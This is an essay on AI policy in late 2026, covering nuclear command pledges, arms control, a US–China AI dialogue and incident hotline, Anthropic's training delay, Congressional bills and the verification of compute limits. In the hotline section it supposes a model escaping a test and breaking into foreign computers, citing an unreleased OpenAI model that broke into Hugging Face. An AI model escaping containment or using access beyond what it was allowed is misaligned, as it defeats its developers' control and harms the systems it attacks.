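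In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) argues for building defences before AI's ability to help make biological weapons becomes undeniable. Her case is strongest for slow measures, which a government would start too late if it waited for a trigger. The hardest measures in RAND's roadmap would take more than four years to build, and several would be weaker if the United States acted alone. Triggers seem better suited to measures that officials can introduce quickly but that would greatly hinder science, such as tighter limits on biological data.

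## What could slow the race or keep it from ending in nuclear war?

Screening DNA orders and cleaning indoor air can limit the harm done by one careless AI developer. Later defences can do much less in a nuclear war, because almost nothing protects a city once the missiles are in the air. Governments can slow the AI development that might cause a crisis, or they can try to stop a crisis from ending in a launch. They have mostly tried to prevent a launch, and mostly by making promises.

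### Pledges of human control

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). At a 2022 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain, France and the United States had made a broader promise to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons.

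The word "informing" matters because the 2024 statement covers only the final decision. A state could keep to it while AI judged whether a radar signal was an attack, wrote the president's briefing and ranked the possible responses, as long as a person gave final approval. In the incident with the Chinese ship, a chatbot's mistake led to preparations for an armed boarding even though people made every decision.

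The pledges also don't specify which human must be in control or how much time that person must have. A junior officer with launch authority could meet the requirement, as could a president who has four minutes to read a machine's recommendation. The pledges don't clearly cover conventional weapons either. A drone that chose its own targets and hit a nuclear missile base could start a nuclear crisis without breaking any of them.

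Rivals cannot check whether a state keeps such a promise. An inspector can count missiles, but software that recommends a launch looks much like software that orders one, and an operator could change one into the other after the inspector leaves.

Other countries have tried to strengthen the pledges through the United Nations. In November 2025 the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a nonbinding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems by 115 votes to eight, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia, which own most of the world's nuclear weapons, voted against it.

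These promises may mostly describe what leaders would do anyway, but they could still be useful inside a government. An officer who thinks a new system automates too much can object that it breaks the president's commitment, which is a better argument than a personal worry.

A state can also review its own command systems without anyone else's agreement. The United States did this in the early 1990s, and a December 2021 law ordered a new review of the safety and reliability of American nuclear systems. NTI has urged other nuclear-armed states to do the same. A good review might find that three supposedly independent checks on a warning all depend on one AI system, or that a hacker using AI could break into an old communications link. A review makes an accident less likely, but it does little to reassure a rival because the findings usually stay secret.

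### Nuclear arms control in 2026

The older agreements on nuclear weapons have weakened. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, which are mostly on long-range missiles. While it worked, the two countries carried out more than 300 inspections and exchanged about 25,000 notifications on their forces. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so the treaty provided little information well before it expired.

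AI could make missiles easier to track, and a government that fears this might respond by building more of them. A cap prevents that, and inspections show each side that the other is keeping to it. Without caps or inspections, planners have to guess how many weapons their rival will have in ten years, and they tend to overestimate.

A replacement would be difficult to negotiate. Trump wants China to take part, but China argues that the two larger nuclear powers should make deep cuts first. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China had only about 600 warheads in 2025.

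The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, and nearly every country belongs to it. Its members meet about every five years to review how well it is working. In May 2026, they ended their third review conference in a row without agreeing on a final document. Such a document could have included a common pledge on AI in nuclear command, backed by far more countries than the statement by Biden and Xi.

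The war in Ukraine and mistrust between the nuclear powers, not AI, were the main causes of these failures. But if AI makes governments doubt their deterrents, fewer agreements will limit how they react than would have ten years ago.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have made some progress on AI itself. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start talks on it, which would be the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). American and Chinese officials discussed AI alongside trade in September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. When Xi visited Washington a few days later, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about incidents.

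Each government published its own text. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
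| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only systems far beyond human ability. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but China's announcement calls the technology AI. The difference is small, but two governments that describe the same agreement differently on the first day may also disagree about what counts as an incident.

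Neither text defines one. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) adds that nobody has explained what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The Chinese side seems to have wanted these details settled in November. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites someone involved in the negotiations who said there had been too little time for specifics in September. It proposes that the two countries agree on grades of risk, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what happens if one of them fails to report. It also calls for other countries to have more say in AI governance. Michael Kratsios,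 the White House's science adviser, had already ruled out something close to that last idea, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had a more limited agenda. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These topics would have given both governments something useful to discuss, even without a wider agreement.

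### Did the November talks take place?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. There is no clear public evidence that officials also held the promised session of the dialogue, or that the incident channel is working. Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither. On 24 November, a caption in Gilad Abiri's article in Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, still described the next session as due that month. Officials may have met privately, or combined the session with the preparations for Shenzhen.

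Trump and Xi may have made a new promise about military AI when they met. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such a promise would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covers only nuclear weapons.

Bessent described the agreement in two ways, though. He said once that it covered "any military decisions", and another time that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a general had approved the operation. Xinhua's account says Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention a promise about the armed forces. Until both governments publish the same wording, it is safer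 to treat the agreement as an American description of a conversation.

Trump also told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Three days before the meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

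### What can a hotline do?

Lonergan points out that the dialogue and the channel would not restrain either country's AI development, and that neither includes enforcement or verification. She suggests judging them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding between rivals. Rivals used several such measures during the Cold War.

During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's long messages. The American and Soviet governments set up a direct link the following year. It carried written text because leaders might misunderstand each other on the telephone. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, the two governments exchanged about 20 messages over it. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS *Liberty*, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading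 towards the fighting were going to help the ship. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

An AI channel could work similarly. Suppose an American company's model escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company's computers, as an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. Chinese officials might think the US government was preparing an attack. A quick message explaining the accident and helping them stop the model could prevent a reprisal.

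How far they should believe the warning depends on how often an attacker would send a false one. In an invented example, China initially puts the chance of a deliberate American attack at 20%. It expects an innocent American government to send a warning 90% of the time, and an attacking one to send a false warning 30% of the time as cover. China should then lower its estimate to about 8% if a warning arrives and raise it to about 64% if none does.

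That second number is a problem, since a government can be silent because it does not know what has happened. A company that discovers its model has broken into foreign computers might spend days talking to its lawyers before it calls Washington. The channel would work much better if each country also required its developers to report serious incidents to their government at once. Without such a rule, setting up a channel could make a government look guilty when it is silent only because it hasn't been told about an incident.

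Cold War agreements were also more specific about when to call. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and of unidentified objects on their warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. In 1987 they agreed to set up centres, staffed around the clock, to exchange notifications. The AI channel has no published triggers or staffing arrangements of this kind.

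Even a clear warning can fail to reach the people who need it. In 1995 Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a scientific rocket, but the message did not reach the Russian radar operators. They thought the rocket might be an American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. An alert about an AI incident would similarly have to reach the people who watch for cyberattacks and missiles, rather than a trade official who negotiated the agreement.

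China's record with hotlines is also discouraging. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in 2001, US officials spent hours trying to get Chinese officials to answer. In 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing has sometimes treated talking during a crisis as a concession. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports a September agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications. That agreement may therefore matter as much for nuclear risk as the AI channel does.

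China appears to take the underlying danger seriously. In a 2021 position paper quoted by Lonergan, it warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation". A communication channel also requires little of either country, since neither has to give up any of its AI. It would help with accidents and misunderstandings, but not if a government had correctly understood its rival's plans and decided to attack.

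### Anthropic's delay

Hotlines do not change the speed of the race. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic tried to slow down a little by itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could improve its security and its methods for controlling the model. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research would continue.

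Anthropic is pausing the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones.

The training delay will probably have very little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the six-week delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of its length.

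A six-week delay by one company could gain the world much less than six weeks. Suppose three companies are on course to develop the same dangerous capability in 300, 310 and 340 days. If the first delays by 42 days, the second gets there on day 310, and the world gains only ten days. The gain is even smaller if the first company's researchers keep finding improvements while they wait. If all three delayed by 42 days, the world would gain up to 42 days.

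This supports the reason Anthropic gave in February for dropping its promise to pause. The delay still has some value, though. Six weeks of security work could make it harder for a spy to steal the model. Anthropic has also shown that a leading company can wait that long, which makes it easier for a competitor or a legislator to ask everyone for a longer wait. Nobody yet knows whether competitors will do the same.

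The release pause does more to prevent biological misuse than to prevent nuclear war. A terrorist cannot use a model that Anthropic has not released. But a foreign government may worry more about a powerful American model that it cannot examine than about one that anyone can buy. If Anthropic kept using such a model internally, outsiders would also find it harder to tell how large the American lead was.

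### Proposals in Congress

A law could make every American developer slow down together, so that no company fell behind another by being careful. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares them. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

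Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least demanding in one important way, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could block a model it considered dangerous, but developers would have no fixed standard to meet beforehand. A company in a hurry would have some reason to release a model first and dispute its safety with the regulator afterward.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model, which is closer to how the United States treats new drugs. The requirement would help keep a dangerous model from the public, but it would come too late to affect a model its developer was already using internally to speed up research.

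The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to regulating the race itself. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. The evaluators could also solve part of the hotline problem, since Washington would hear about an escaped model sooner.

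Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until mid-2028. Congress could shorten the delay, but a new regulator would still need time to hire people who understood the models.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Transformer judged in November that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Trump would still have to sign it, or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto. In Shenzhen, he said of strong AI regulations, "Frankly, I won't allow that," according to BigGo Finance.

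American law also cannot limit Chinese developers, so supporters of racing will say that a national limit on the speed of AI development would give China the lead. That objection is weaker against evaluations and incident reporting, which would delay a company far less than a cap on capabilities would.

### How would anyone verify an international limit?

Slowing the whole race would require at least the United States and China to accept a limit that each could verify the other was keeping. Most proposals would base this limit on computing power, because it depends on physical equipment, which is easier to check than ideas or model parameters that fit on a small disk. A large training run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, a building to house them and a great deal of electricity. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them.

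Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second, and a training run might use 40% of that. A run of 10^26 operations would take 100,000 chips about 29 days. With cooling, the chips would draw around 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. Satellite images and electricity records would probably reveal a site of that size.

In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that considers superintelligence an extreme danger, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The monitoring would help enforce the ban, since even the largest unmonitored group would need about five years to reach that limit. Such a treaty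 would stop the development of frontier models almost entirely. A milder one might ban only runs much larger than today's.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ways to detect violations. Intelligence agencies could monitor a country from outside, using satellites, data on energy use, customs and financial records, and whistleblowers. With the country's permission, inspectors could visit data centres, chip factories and AI companies. In future, chips might report where they are or how their owners are using them.

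*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how chip inspections might work. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a full record of its training runs. Inspectors would then check that the fingerprints on a random sample of chips matched the record, and rerun small parts of the training to confirm that the record was accurate.

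The sample can be small. If a developer secretly used 5% of its chips for a banned run, inspectors who checked 60 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one used for the run. This works for any number of chips in declared data centres, but it can't detect the use of undeclared chips.

Hidden chips are the more serious problem. If the world had 5 million advanced chips and inspectors could account for 98% of them, the missing 100,000 would be enough for a run of 10^26 operations in a month. Smugglers have already taken AI chips into China despite American export controls, so some of the world's stock is hard to trace. Tracking new chips from the factory would be easier than finding old ones. If governments started early, their records would gradually improve as the old chips wore out or became outdated.

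### Why better algorithms weaken a limit

A fixed limit on computing power becomes less effective every year because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that the amount needed falls to about a sixth each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two.

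| Years from now | Operations needed for the same model | H100s needed to train it in a month | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 100,000 | 140 megawatts |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 17,000 | 23 megawatts |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2,800 | 4 megawatts |

A site that draws 140 megawatts is hard to hide, but one that draws four would look like any of thousands of ordinary data centres. The treaty would have to lower its limit every year to have the same effect, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

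A treaty that limits only the computation used to train AI models could fail to stop the frontier from advancing as algorithms improve. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. A treaty that banned only training runs above 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law on frontier AI, would have permitted all of those models.

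Limits on computing power would still slow AI progress. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A cap on the total number of chips a company uses would therefore slow the discovery of better algorithms, but a cap on the computing power used in any single training run mostly would not.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would restrict research on better algorithms directly. That seems much harder to verify, since a few people can do the work at a whiteboard, and it would mean policing what scientists may study. Governments could instead limit what models can do and test them before release or further training. This would avoid the problem with algorithms, but inspectors would need access to each country's best models, and a developer could show them a weaker one.

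### Objections to a limit

Because many people doubt that a rival would stop, the limit could take effect only once both countries had admitted inspectors, and lapse if either expelled them. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union, though bitter rivals, agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and let each other watch. They had eliminated 2,692 missiles by 1991. But the negotiations had taken about six years, much longer than AI developers are likely to wait, and missiles are far easier to count than experiments.

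A limit could preserve the leader's advantage or let its rival catch up, depending on how governments write it. Suppose the United States has ten units of computing power and China has four. A freeze on new chips would make that gap permanent, so China would probably refuse it. The United States would probably reject an equal ceiling of 12 units each, which would let China catch up. The naval treaty of 1922 allowed Japan a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States, which Japanese nationalists resented, and Japan withdrew in the 1930s. A compromise might put an equal ceiling on the most dangerous systems and leave ordinary uses of AI alone. That would suit the Chinese government if it is more interested in using AI in factories than in building superintelligence.

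Inspections might also reveal secrets, such as the design of a model or the location of a data centre that a hostile government would want to bomb. Shavit's method reduces the first risk by using a fingerprint, a short number calculated from the model's parameters. The fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the parameters, but it would no longer match if the developer altered the record. Inspectors could also run their checks on computers that stay inside the building. Militaries would still hesitate to let foreigners near chips that run their planning software, but a treaty that exempted military sites would leave an obvious place to cheat.

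Large data centres are hard to hide from a superpower anyway, so disclosing their locations may give away less than governments fear. A country that can see that its rival is not training a superintelligence also has less reason to attack. In that respect, verification offers much of what supporters of deterrence by sabotage want, without the need for sabotage.

A treaty limiting AI training could cause a crisis if it collapsed. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that others would have time to respond if it broke the rules. The warning time for AI could be much shorter. A country that had obeyed a limit on training but kept 100,000 chips for other work could start a banned training run on the day it withdrew and finish within a month. A rival that needed two months to confirm this and decide how to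 respond would be too late. Negotiators could lengthen the warning by setting the limit well below the level they fear, or by also capping the number of chips, but either step would make the treaty harder to agree on.
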